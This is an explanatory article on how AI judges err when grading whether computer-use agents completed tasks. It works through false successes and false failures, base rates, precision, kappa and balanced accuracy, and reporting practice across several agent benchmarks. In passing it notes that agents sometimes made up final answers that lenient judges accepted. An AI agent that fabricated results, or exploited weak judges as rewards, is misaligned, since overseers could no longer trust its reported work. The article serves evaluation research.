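# False successes and false failures: how AI judges err when grading whether an agent finished its task

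## What a completion judge decides and the two ways it errs

An AI agent is a language model that operates a computer in a loop. It receives the state of the screen, as an image or as text taken from the page, chooses an action such as a click or a typed phrase, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. People give agents tasks like finding a flight or updating a spreadsheet, and increasingly they use a second language model to judge whether the agent finished. This second model, or a larger system built around one, is a completion judge. It reads the record of what the agent did and returns a verdict of "completed" or "not completed". A *false success* is a verdict of "completed" when the agent did not finish the task, and a *false failure* is a verdict of "not completed" when it did.

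*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a small web task. On a self-hosted classified-ads site, a user wants the agent to find a listing for a Google Pixel phone and make an offer in a comment. The agent fills in the search bar, opens a listing, writes its comment and stops. The full record of that try, including the screenshots, the actions, the reasoning the agent wrote along the way and any closing message, is an *attempt* (many papers say "trajectory"). A programmer can grade it by writing a *rule-based checker*, a script for this task alone that inspects the final answer or the state of the site, for instance by looking for a new comment under the right listing. An expert can instead read the attempt and decide whether the agent finished the task. Researchers usually take the expert's verdict as the *reference label*, the standard against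 which they score the other grading methods. The third option is an AI judge, which reads the attempt and grades it without a script or an expert.

Checkers take little compute to run, but they are tedious to write and misgrade answers their author did not foresee. For example, a checker written for one Pixel listing may reject another that suits the request just as well. Lù and colleagues describe a real case from another task, which asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the checker accepted only the bare name and marked the attempt as a failure.

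A checker that can read an application's state directly, though, can be much more accurate than a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two, using the same checklist for both, on 120 finished attempts that human annotators had also graded. The checker matched the human verdict 113 times and the judge 95 times. The judge could use only what was visible, sometimes a narrow window of a terminal, while the checker read the exact state the agent left. Developers use judges mainly because most tasks people want done on the live web have no checker, and nobody is going to write one for each of the tens of thousands of tasks in a training set.

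*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) phrases the judge's question as "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" This question concerns only the outcome, separate from how well the agent carried out the steps. An agent that reaches the right product and then hits a login wall earns full marks for its conduct but still fails the task, because the user's cart is empty. Judging the outcome still leaves room for opinion. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user would forgive $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an unrequested warranty.

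An orderly finish doesn't prove that the agent completed the task either. In an example from *AgentHorizon* (2026), the agent makes an early mistake when drawing a shape, then recolours and exports the drawing as the user asked, so everything after the mistake looks right.

Judges make both errors in practice. A user on a shopping site wanted the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, reported what it had found and stopped, and a judge that Lù and colleagues were testing accepted this as a purchase. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one error of each kind, both made by its two comparison judges. In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips, but both judges passed it. In the other, the agent set up a playback queue in the requested order, but both judges failed it because only the app's own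 database could confirm the order.

### What the verdicts are for

The most visible use is in reporting results. *RMSWeb* (2026) gives its scores on three live-web benchmarks as "LLM-judged task success". A score of 40% on such a measure means that the judge accepted 40% of the attempts, so the score depends on both the agent and the judge.

Developers also use verdicts to select training examples. They run an existing agent on many tasks, keep the attempts that the judge accepts and train a new agent to imitate them. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an elaborate version of this filtering. On live websites, a judge scores each attempt against a list of criteria for the task. On synthetic sites, for tasks that change stored data, the developers combine a checker with a judge: they compute how the database changed during the attempt and ask a language model whether that change is the intended one.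 A separate judge rates efficiency, since a correct attempt full of loops makes a poor training example.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to do more of whatever earns a reward, and the judge's verdict can serve as that reward. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge in this way. A typical training run makes about 43,200 calls to the judge and costs about $545. No research team would grade that many attempts by hand, so the agent learns from the judge's verdicts even when they are wrong.

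A single project can use judges in all three ways. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmarks' official judges for its reported scores, its own judge to filter attempts down to 51,700 training examples, and a judge for the reward. It validates the reward judge with a single figure, 88% agreement with human evaluations, which doesn't show how much of the remaining 12% consists of false successes and how much of false failures.

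### The judges of 2024

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built some of the first general-purpose judges for agents that use websites and phones. One design gave GPT-4V, a model that reads images, the user's request, the list of actions and the final screenshot. Another had one model describe the screenshot and a second, text-only model reason from the description. The instructions for web tasks distinguished requests for information, requests to reach a page and requests to change something. The judge also had to look for missing steps, such as failing to sort a shop's searches before listing the top ones. It wrote out its reasoning and then a status, "success" or "failure".

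On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted sites with hand-written checkers, the three main judge variants agreed with the checkers on 74% to 82% of attempts. On Android phone tasks, they agreed with human labels on 90% to 93%. The judges saw only the last screen in these tests because earlier screens had not helped in preliminary trials. Pan and colleagues suspected that the models of the time handled long inputs poorly.

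*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that seeing earlier screenshots helped the judge. The paper introduced a web agent, a benchmark of 643 tasks on fifteen popular websites, and a judge, again GPT-4V, that received the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots. On a subset of 300 tasks, the judge agreed with human labels 75.3% of the time when it had one screenshot and 85.3% when it had all of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater answers "completed", rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Before discussing their disagreements, the human annotators had a kappa of 0.7 among themselves, on a version of the statistic for several raters. By these measures the judge seemed about as reliable as a person, and other researchers adopted it widely.

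*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested several judges on newer agents and found comparatively low agreement for the WebVoyager judge, with many false successes, mainly because agents sometimes made up their final answers and the judge accepted them. When Rosset and colleagues ran the judge with GPT-4o on two sets of human-labeled attempts, it accepted 45% of the failed attempts in one set and 60% in the other. The judge's 85.3% agreement was measured on one agent, which completed 59.1% of the whole benchmark by human count, and may not carry over to other agents and harder tasks.

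Judge designs have also changed. *AgentHorizon* distinguishes direct judges, which receive the whole attempt in one request, from agentic judges, which use tools to look up specific observations. One of its attempts runs to 195 steps, so someone could reasonably prefer a judge that can search.

### Four cells and four rates

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 attempts, and 150 truly succeed. That share is realistic for a hard benchmark, since the WebArena agent that Pan and colleagues worked with completed 15.6% of its tasks in their own run. The judge accepts 80% of the true successes and 20% of the true failures.

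| | Truly completed | Truly not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 120 | 170 (false successes) | 290 |
| Judge refuses | 30 (false failures) | 680 | 710 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of these cells, and they differ in what goes under the line.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | of the attempts the judge accepted, the share that truly succeeded | 120 / 290 = 41% |
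| Recall, or true positive rate | of the attempts that truly succeeded, the share the judge accepted | 120 / 150 = 80% |
| False positive rate | of the attempts that truly failed, the share the judge accepted | 170 / 850 = 20% |
| False negative rate | of the attempts that truly succeeded, the share the judge refused | 30 / 150 = 20% |

Recall and the false negative rate share a denominator and always add up to one. Precision is calculated from the top row of the first table, which includes both successes and failures, while the other three measures each use a single column. Precision therefore changes with the proportion of attempts that succeed, even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. With 500 true successes in 1,000 attempts, the same judge would accept 400 of them and 100 failures, for a precision of 80%.

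In this example, more than half of the work the judge accepts is unfinished, even though it grades 80% of successes and 80% of failures correctly. This happens because failed attempts are so much more common that 20% of them outnumber 80% of the successful ones. The 170 false successes are 17% of all attempts, 20% of failed attempts and 59% of accepted attempts, so readers learn very little from one of these percentages without its denominator.

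### Where the denominators get mixed up

Lù and colleagues found that no judge they tested reached 70% precision overall, and mistakenly described this as "30% of trajectories are erroneously marked as successful". The 30% is a share of the attempts the judge accepted. It would be a share of all attempts only if the judge accepted every one.

In Lù and colleagues' WebArena results, averaged over the four agents, their GPT-4o judge accepted about 49% of attempts with a precision of 70.2%. About 30% of the accepted attempts were therefore failures, but these made up only roughly 14% of all attempts. Their warning that an agent trained on accepted attempts would learn from many bad ones still holds, because that training uses only accepted attempts, so the 30% figure is the relevant one.

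To check the human reference labels in AgentRewardBench, Rosset and colleagues drew 30 attempts that its annotators had labelled successful, had their own expert review them, and judged 8 to be failures. They report this as a false positive rate of about 0.27. But every attempt in the sample had been labelled successful, so 8 out of 30 is instead the share of acceptances that were wrong, or one minus precision.

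A false positive rate is calculated over all true failures, including those the annotators correctly rejected, which the sample leaves out. The real rate is very likely lower than 0.27, because the benchmark has far more failures than successes. The main results table in the same paper uses the term in its ordinary sense, so the 0.27 can't be compared with the 0.45 listed there for the WebVoyager judge.

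*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) may be a third case. It generates training examples for desktop agents and filters them with a judge. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 87 of 100 attempts sampled "after verification", which the paper reports as 87% accuracy. If the sample came only from attempts that the judge had admitted, as the wording suggests, then 87% is the judge's precision, and the number of good attempts it rejected is unknown.

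### Which error costs more

Which error does more harm depends on how the verdict is used. Pan and colleagues had agents retry tasks that their judge marked as failed. In their preliminary study, false failures did more harm, because an agent that has to redo a finished task nearly always fails the second time, whereas a false success only denies it another try. When a judge selects training examples, false successes do more harm. A false failure discards a good example, which developers can replace by running more attempts, but a false success gives the next agent a failed attempt to imitate. With the judge in the running example, 170 of the 290 selected attempts would be failures. Lù and colleagues therefore rank judges by precision and treat recall as a matter of saving samples. They also want few false successes when the verdict is used as a reward, because these add noise to the training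 signal. In a reported success rate, one false failure cancels one false success. This does no harm if only the total is needed, but both verdicts are still wrong for anyone who wants to know which tasks the agent can do.

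## Why raw agreement misleads when most attempts fail, and what to report instead

The judge in the running example correctly accepts 120 successes and rejects 680 failures, so it is right on 800 of 1,000 attempts. Its raw agreement with the reference labels, or accuracy, is 80%. A program that prints "failed" for every attempt, without reading any of them, is right about all 850 failures and scores 85%.

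The judge and the "always failed" program differ only on the 290 attempts that the judge accepts. The judge is right about the 120 that succeeded and wrong about the 170 that failed, so it grades 50 fewer attempts correctly than the program does, which accounts for the five-percentage-point gap. A judge therefore beats "always failed" on accuracy only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of the attempts it accepts were truly finished.

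The judge is still more useful than the program. Successes make up 41% of the attempts it accepts, compared with 15% of all attempts, while the program finds none. Accuracy misses this difference because it counts a rejected failure as much as an accepted success, and most attempts on a hard benchmark fail. The 85.3% agreement that He and colleagues reported didn't have this problem, since their agent finished about 59% of its tasks. In the running example, the program reaches 85% by rejecting every attempt.

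### The same comparison on published results

Rosset and colleagues tested several judges on 106 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, a live-web benchmark, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase supplied the labels. The judges were the WebVoyager judge, a newer one called WebJudge, and the team's own Universal Verifier, which scores an attempt against a list of criteria written for the task. The results table gives accuracy and both error rates but no base rate. Simple algebra recovers it. If b is the base rate, then

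accuracy = b × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

The WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o has a published accuracy of 0.48, a false negative rate of 0.12 and a false positive rate of 0.60. If b is the share of attempts that succeeded, then 0.48 = 0.88b + 0.40(1 − b), so 0.08 = 0.48b and b is about 0.17. The published figures are rounded, but the number of successes must be a whole number, and 17 out of 106 (16%) fits the figures for all five judge configurations. A judge that marked every attempt as failed would therefore be right on 89 of the 106.

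| Judge and model | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 48% | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 64% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Always "failed" | 84% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, worked out from the published error rates.)

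All four configurations of the older judges are less accurate than always answering "failed". The Universal Verifier is slightly more accurate. In a typical run it accepts about 12 of the true successes and about 7 of the failures, so it grades about five more attempts correctly than always answering "failed" would. If coin tosses decided those 19 attempts, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. Accuracy on this set therefore can't show that the Universal Verifier is better than always answering "failed". That is a fault of the statistic, since a judge that accepts 69% of successes and 8% of failures is clearly telling them apart.

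The base rate also depends on which labels one uses. The annotators graded each attempt both before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, and the table above uses the later labels. The earlier labels imply about 29 successes. Always answering "failed" matches 73% of the earlier labels, and the Universal Verifier matches 79%.

Other published results also compare poorly with always answering "failed". On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific desktop software, *VeriCUA* reports 71.6% accuracy for a baseline judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. The agent succeeded in 23.7% of the 169 episodes, so a judge that always answers "failed" would score 76.3%. A second baseline, in which a model writes a checking script for each task, scores 76.9%, which is one more correct episode than always answering "failed".

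*An Illusion of Progress?*, the paper that introduced Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge, reports each agent's success rate as measured by humans, so readers can compare a judge's agreement on each agent with the agreement from marking every attempt as failed. That baseline would have matched the human labels on 72% of attempts by the agent Agent-E and 70% of attempts by Browser Use. A judge taken from an earlier project, AgentTrek, matched them on 64.3% and 63.3%. The WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o exceeded the baseline by about three points for Agent-E and one point for Browser Use.

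Raw agreement can also mislead about which agents a judge grades well. WebJudge on o4-mini agreed with humans on 86.3% of Agent-E's attempts and 83.7% of those by OpenAI's Operator. Operator completed 61.3% of its tasks, so a judge that always answered "completed" would agree with humans on 61.3% of its attempts. WebJudge beats the best such constant verdict by 22 points for Operator and 14 for Agent-E. Cohen's kappa, computed from the published agreement and success rates, is 0.66 for both agents.

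### How precision depends on the base rate

Precision avoids the free credit for refused failures, but the base rate enters it too. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N attempts, the judge accepts N × b × r true successes and N × (1 − b) × f failures, so

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

It is easier to see what is going on if one divides the first kind of accepted attempt by the second:

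accepted successes per accepted failure = b / (1 − b) × r / f.

The first factor describes the agent and its tasks, and the second describes the judge. In the running example, r / f is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. At a base rate of 50%, the judge therefore accepts 4 successes for each failure it accepts, and its precision is 80%. At 15%, the ratio falls to 0.71 and precision to 41%, and at 5% they fall to 0.21 and 17%. When fewer than one attempt in five succeeds, the ratio is below one and the judge is less accurate than always answering "failed".

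The formula can also be solved for the highest false positive rate a developer can accept. Suppose a developer wants 90% of the selected training examples to be genuine successes, and the judge's recall stays at 80%. The false positive rate then has to be no more than about 1.6% at a base rate of 15%, and under 0.5% at a base rate of 5%. A false positive rate that is negligible on an easy benchmark can therefore let too many failed attempts into the training data on a hard one.

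The agent's success rate can greatly affect a judge's precision. The final-screenshot judge that did badly on ScienceBoard had a precision of 42.9% there, compared with 68.2% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks where the agent succeeded 44.3% of the time. If the judge had kept its OSWorld recall (75.0%) and false positive rate (27.9%) on ScienceBoard, the lower success rate alone would have reduced its precision to about 45%. Worse judging therefore accounts for only two or three of the 25 points it lost.

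A judge can also behave very differently on two benchmarks where its precision is the same. In the tests by Lù and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge that read a text version of the final page had a precision of 63.0% on both VisualWebArena, whose web tasks depend on images, and WorkArena++, a set of office tasks in business software. We can reconstruct the counts from the success rates they report for each agent.

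| | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 276 | 348 |
| True successes | 79 (29%) | 52 (15%) |
| Accepted successes | 68 | 29 |
| Accepted failures | 40 | 17 |
| Precision | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Recall | 86% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |

The judge was far stricter on WorkArena++, where it rejected almost half of the attempts that had completed the task. Its strictness alone would have raised precision, but the scarcity of successes there offset the gain. A table of precision by benchmark, like theirs, does not show this.

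Precisions from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared unless the base rates match. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tests judges on 272 OSWorld attempts, deliberately balanced at 139 successes and 133 failures. Its best method, which requires several prompts to agree, reaches 89.8% precision. The agents that produced those attempts had success rates of 25.9% to 50.8% on the full benchmark. If the method's recall and false positive rate stayed the same across all the weakest agent's attempts, its precision would be about 75%, and at a base rate of 15% it would be about 60%. That assumption is generous, because *CUARewardBench* leaves out the hardest and easiest tasks.

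Precision also doesn't account for the successes that a judge marks as failures. When *An Illusion of Progress?* ran WebJudge on the attempts that Lù and colleagues had labelled, the o4-mini version had the highest precision of any AI judge, 82.0%. But it was so strict that its success rates differed from the human ones by 10.5 points on average. The GPT-4o version had a lower precision, 73.7%, but its success rates differed from the human ones by only 5.9 points on average.

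### What the other statistics leave out

Most of the alternatives reduce the four counts to one number. The next table applies them to the running example's judge at three base rates, and to "always failed" at the example's own base rate of 15%. TP is the number of true successes accepted, FP the number of false successes, FN the number of false failures, and TN the number of true failures refused.

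| Statistic | How to compute it | 50% succeed | 15% succeed | 5% succeed | "Always failed" at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 41% | 17% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 96% | 99% | 85% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0 |
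| Matthews correlation | correlation between verdicts and labels | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0 by convention |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Youden's J | recall − false positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ignores correctly rejected failures, so a judge that always answers "failed" scores zero. A judge that always answers "completed" scores well when successes are common. Its F1 is 2b / (1 + b) at base rate b, or 0.67 when half the attempts succeed. Rosset and colleagues also used a second set of 140 attempts, labelled in-house, and the same algebra as before puts its base rate near 58%. Always answering "completed" would score 0.73 on that set. The WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o also scores 0.73, and two of the other three older configurations score lower.

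F1 also depends on which verdict counts as positive. In the running example, the judge's 1,000 verdicts give an F1 of 0.55 if "completed" is positive and 0.87 if "failed" is positive.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance agreement. In the running example, 15% of attempts are completed according to the reference labels and 29% according to the judge, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.29 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 0.647. With raw agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.647) / (1 − 0.647) = 0.43. A judge that gives every attempt the same verdict gets a kappa of zero, even though always answering "not completed" would give 85% raw agreement here.

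But chance agreement rises as successes get rarer, and kappa falls with it even if the judge makes the same errors. Statisticians know this as the kappa paradox: two raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. If q is the share of attempts that the judge accepts, then

kappa = J × 2b(1 − b) / (b(1 − q) + q(1 − b)).

The multiplier is one when b is a half, or when the judge accepts exactly as many attempts as succeeded. It is well below one for a lenient judge on a hard benchmark. Judged by kappa alone, WebJudge on o4-mini looks much worse on the Browserbase set than on the in-house set (0.26 versus 0.44), but its J is slightly higher (0.48 versus 0.45).

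The same paradox appeared among the Browserbase annotators. On the 103 tasks that two people graded, their agreement rose from 79.6% before they saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts to 82.5% afterwards, yet their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Nearly all the labels they changed went from success to failure, which made successes rarer and raised chance agreement from roughly 53% to 63%. Three fewer disagreements didn't offset that rise. Kappas are therefore comparable within one labelled set but a poor guide across sets, and any fixed cut-off for "good" agreement will be harder to reach on a hard benchmark.

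**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. It equals the square root of the product of J, which ignores the base rate, and (precision + negative predictive value − 1), which depends on it heavily, so its own dependence on the base rate falls in between. In the running example it falls from 0.60 to 0.31, more slowly than kappa. Swapping the counts of false successes and false failures leaves the Matthews correlation, accuracy, F1 and kappa unchanged, so none of the four shows which kind of error a judge makes more often.

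**Negative predictive value** is the share of refused attempts that truly failed, the counterpart of precision for refusals. Even a poor judge can score high on it when a benchmark is hard, because most attempts fail. The judge in the running example scores 96%, but refusing every attempt would score 85%. At a base rate of 5%, the corresponding figures are 99% and 95%. *CUARewardBench* reports negative predictive value with precision, which at least covers both kinds of verdict. Because its set is balanced, the floor for each metric is close to 50%.

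**Balanced accuracy and Youden's J** carry the same information, since balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2. Both depend only on recall and the false positive rate, each measured within one true class, so the mix of successes and failures doesn't affect them. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use these measures to choose judges, at least when comparing how often models pass a task or break a rule. They object that accuracy, precision and F1 shift with class imbalance and the choice of positive class, and can favour judges that distort the rates being compared.

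J suits that purpose because a higher J preserves more of the real difference between agents. The judge accepts a share f + b × J of an agent's attempts. If two agents' true success rates differ by 10 points, and the judge has the same error rates for both, the measured difference is J × 10 points, or 6 points in the running example.

The choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy can change which judge looks best. *VeriCUA* compares four judges on OSReward-Hard, a set of 284 difficult recorded attempts with human labels. TRM, which scores each attempt from 1 to 5 in a single call, comes last by accuracy (57.4%) but second by balanced accuracy (64.8%).

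The paper's set descriptions don't give the share of successes, b, for these 284 attempts, but the published scores put a limit on it. Accuracy minus balanced accuracy equals (b − 0.5) × (recall − specificity). A single-call judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an accuracy of 59.2% and a balanced accuracy of 68.1%. Another of the paper's tables shows that more than half of the attempts failed, so b is below 0.5 and the judge's recall must exceed its specificity. Because recall can't be more than 100%, that difference is at most about 0.64, which means b is at most about 36%. A judge that always answers "failed" would therefore have an accuracy of at least about 64%, higher than TRM's and slightly higher than the 63.4% of CUAJudge, a checklist-based judge.

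J has weaknesses too. It gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate, whatever the judge is used for. Suppose a stricter judge accepts 62% of successes and 2% of failures. Its J is 0.60, the same as in the running example, but of the 1,000 attempts it would accept 93 successes and 17 failures, for a precision of 85% instead of 41%. That is a large difference for anyone selecting training examples.

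A high J can also come from failures that are easy to spot. Rosset and colleagues split the 1,302 attempts labelled by Lù and colleagues according to whether the agent stopped by itself or ran out of steps. The agent succeeded in 312 of the 595 attempts where it stopped by itself and in 44 of the 707 where it ran out of steps. A rule that labels an attempt "completed" whenever the agent stopped by itself, and ignores everything else, has a recall of 88%, a false positive rate of 30% and a J of 0.58, nearly that of the running example's judge. Its precision is 52% and its F1 is 0.66. NNetNav, one of the AI judges that Lù and colleagues tested on the larger part of this collection, has a precision of 52.5% and an F1 of 0.64. A judge ought to beat this stopping rule as well as the weaker baseline of "always failed". A fairer test would report the judge's error rates on the self-stopped attempts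 alone, where the base rate is 52% and the outcome is hard to guess.

**The area under the ROC curve** applies to judges that output a score, such as TRM's 1 to 5. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off for acceptance changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over every possible cut-off, including those that accept half of all failures, which nobody would use on a hard benchmark. Two judges with equal areas can differ sharply at false positive rates below 2% or 3%, the range that matters for selecting examples. A judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts has one point to plot, and the area equals its balanced accuracy.

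The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same cut-offs and shows more clearly what happens when successes are rare. But a judge that scores at random gets an area under it equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.50 would be a strong result when 5% of attempts succeed and no better than chance when half do. Neither area gives the error rates at the cut-off in use.

### What evaluators report

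Authors' choices follow their purposes to some extent, but the variety makes it hard to compare judges across papers.

| Source | Main statistics | Share of successes in the labelled attempts | What readers have to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Precision for each benchmark, with recall and F1 overall | 27% | False positive rate |
| *An Illusion of Progress?* | Agreement, with human and judge success rates for each agent | 28% to 61%, by agent | Both error rates |
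| Rosset and colleagues | Accuracy, F1, kappa and both error rates | About 58% in-house, 16% Browserbase | Base rate and precision |
| *VeriCUA*, live machines | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1, false positive rate and share decided | 44% on OSWorld, 24% on ScienceBoard | Little |
| *VeriCUA*, recorded attempts | Accuracy and balanced accuracy | At most about 36% on OSReward-Hard | Both error rates |
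| *CUARewardBench* | Precision and negative predictive value | 51%, by design | Precision at an agent's real success rate |

Readers can sometimes work out the number of false successes and false failures when a report omits them. The agreement rate gives the total number of errors, and the gap between the judge's success rate and the human one gives the difference between the two kinds. On Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, humans gave an agent called SeeAct a success rate of 30.7%, WebJudge on o4-mini gave it 30.0%, and the two agreed on 85.3% of attempts. WebJudge therefore made 44 errors, of which 23 were false failures and 21 were false successes. The success rates differed by only 0.7 points because these errors nearly cancelled out.

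Such reconstructions don't always work. For the Browserbase attempts, Rosset and colleagues report that WebJudge on GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 0.74, a false negative rate of 0.29 and a false positive rate of 0.26. When the two error rates are this close, accuracy barely depends on the base rate, and the algebra that worked for the WebVoyager judge gives a meaningless result.

### A minimum set

None of this would be necessary if authors reported the four counts for each judge and each labelled set. Readers could then calculate every statistic above except the two areas, as well as the score a judge would get by always answering "success" or always answering "failure". Authors should also report the base rate and whose labels it comes from. When attempts come from several agents or benchmarks, they should report the four counts separately for each, because pooling hides differences like the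 one between VisualWebArena and WorkArena++.

When a judge can abstain, reports should list its abstentions in a separate column. *VeriCUA* counts them as verdicts of "failed" when it computes accuracy. On ScienceBoard, its own judge abstained on about 50 of the 169 episodes, and roughly 37 of those counted as correct only because the agent had failed, as they would for a program that always prints "failed". The paper also gives accuracy on the decided episodes (91.6%, against 86.4% overall), which lets readers separate the accuracy of the judge's decisions from the effect of its abstentions.

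Authors also need to give intervals, because hard benchmarks contain few successes. If the Universal Verifier accepts 12 of the 17 Browserbase successes and 7 of the 89 failures, its recall is 71%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 87%, and its false positive rate is 8%, with an interval from about 4% to 15%. Its precision is 12 out of 19, or 63%, with an interval from 41% to 81%. These intervals cover only the chance variation from sampling attempts. The judge's verdicts also vary between runs. Over three runs on the same 106 attempts, the false negative rate had a standard deviation of 0.07, equivalent to a little more than one of the 17 successes. On the in-house set, identical prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, a range wide enough to account for many of the improvements that a developer might claim for a new prompt.

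Halving the width of the recall interval takes about four times as many successes, or 68. At a base rate of 16%, that means grading around 425 attempts by hand. A balanced labelled set like that of *CUARewardBench* needs only about 136 attempts, but anyone reporting precision from it must recompute the figure for the base rate at which the judge will be used.

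## How often judges err in each direction, and how sound the reference labels are

Studies of judge errors usually start from AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues built from 1,302 attempts at 351 web tasks. The tasks come from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, WorkArena++ and AssistantBench, which sends agents to real websites. The agents ran on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL). Six experts, all researchers on web agents, reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning to decide whether each agent had reached its goal. Only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts had a second grader, who agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

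Lù and colleagues ran twelve AI judges on the attempts. Precision ranged from 52.5% to 69.8% and recall from 71.5% to 89.8%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had higher precision (83.8%) and lower recall (55.9%) than any of the judges.

| Grader | Precision | Successes refused | Failures accepted (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 44% | 4% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o with captions | 67.7% | 28% | 13% |
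| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 18% | 28% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, page text | 69.8% | 17% | 14% |
| Simple judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 24% | 13% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o mini, page text | 61.5% | 14% | 20% |
| Simple judge, Qwen2.5-VL, page text | 64.3% | 10% | 19% |

(The last column follows from precision, recall and the 27% base rate of the whole collection. It is approximate because the published scores leave out 196 attempts set aside for development.)

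The judge in the running example, which accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures, has error rates typical of this table. The checkers stand out because they accepted perhaps one failure in 25 but rejected nearly half of the attempts that the experts had counted as successes. A benchmark that relies on them therefore makes agents look worse than the experts judged them to be.

### Three judges on two sets of attempts

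Most of the judges in AgentRewardBench (2025) consisted of a single request to a model. Rosset and colleagues tested their more elaborate Universal Verifier on the 140 in-house attempts and the 106 from Browserbase, which they published together in 2026 as CUAVerifierBench. In the in-house set, the same agent, Fara-7B, attempted tasks from another benchmark, WebTailBench. Two annotators graded each Browserbase attempt after practising on ten attempts with known answers.

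| Judge and model | In-house: failures accepted | In-house: successes refused | Browserbase: failures accepted | Browserbase: successes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier hardly ever credits unfinished work, which is what Rosset and colleagues emphasise. It also refuses about a third of the attempts that really succeeded. Someone selecting training examples may be happy with that exchange, but an agent's developer who reads its verdicts as a success rate will see too low a number. (Part of the gap comes from the newer model, since GPT-5.2 also makes the two older judges stricter.)

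The 1% may be too low, because the developers used the in-house set to build the Universal Verifier. One of them worked through 32 versions in three weeks, scoring versions against the set's labels, and a design tuned on a set usually does somewhat worse on fresh attempts. The set also contains only 59 failures, so even zero false successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The Browserbase figure of 8% comes from attempts outside the development set, but its labels have a problem, discussed below.

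WebJudge's acceptance of 40% of failures on the Browserbase set is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. The error rates imply that WebJudge accepted about 48% of those 106 attempts. Rosset and colleagues also scored 298 attempts by the same agent on the same benchmark, and there WebJudge, the benchmark's native judge, accepted 32.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The Universal Verifier's acceptance rate was similar both times, so WebJudge was most likely set up differently. At the lower acceptance rate, and with the same recall, WebJudge would accept a little over 20% of failures.

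### Judges scored against official scripts

*VeriCUA* gives error rates for its two baselines: a single-pass judge that sees only the final screenshot, and a checking script that a model generates for each task. Both use Gemini 3 Flash. The reference label is the verdict of the benchmark's official script.

| Environment | Single-pass judge: failures accepted | Single-pass judge: successes refused | Generated script: failures accepted | Generated script: successes refused |
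|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 30.3% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 21.9% |
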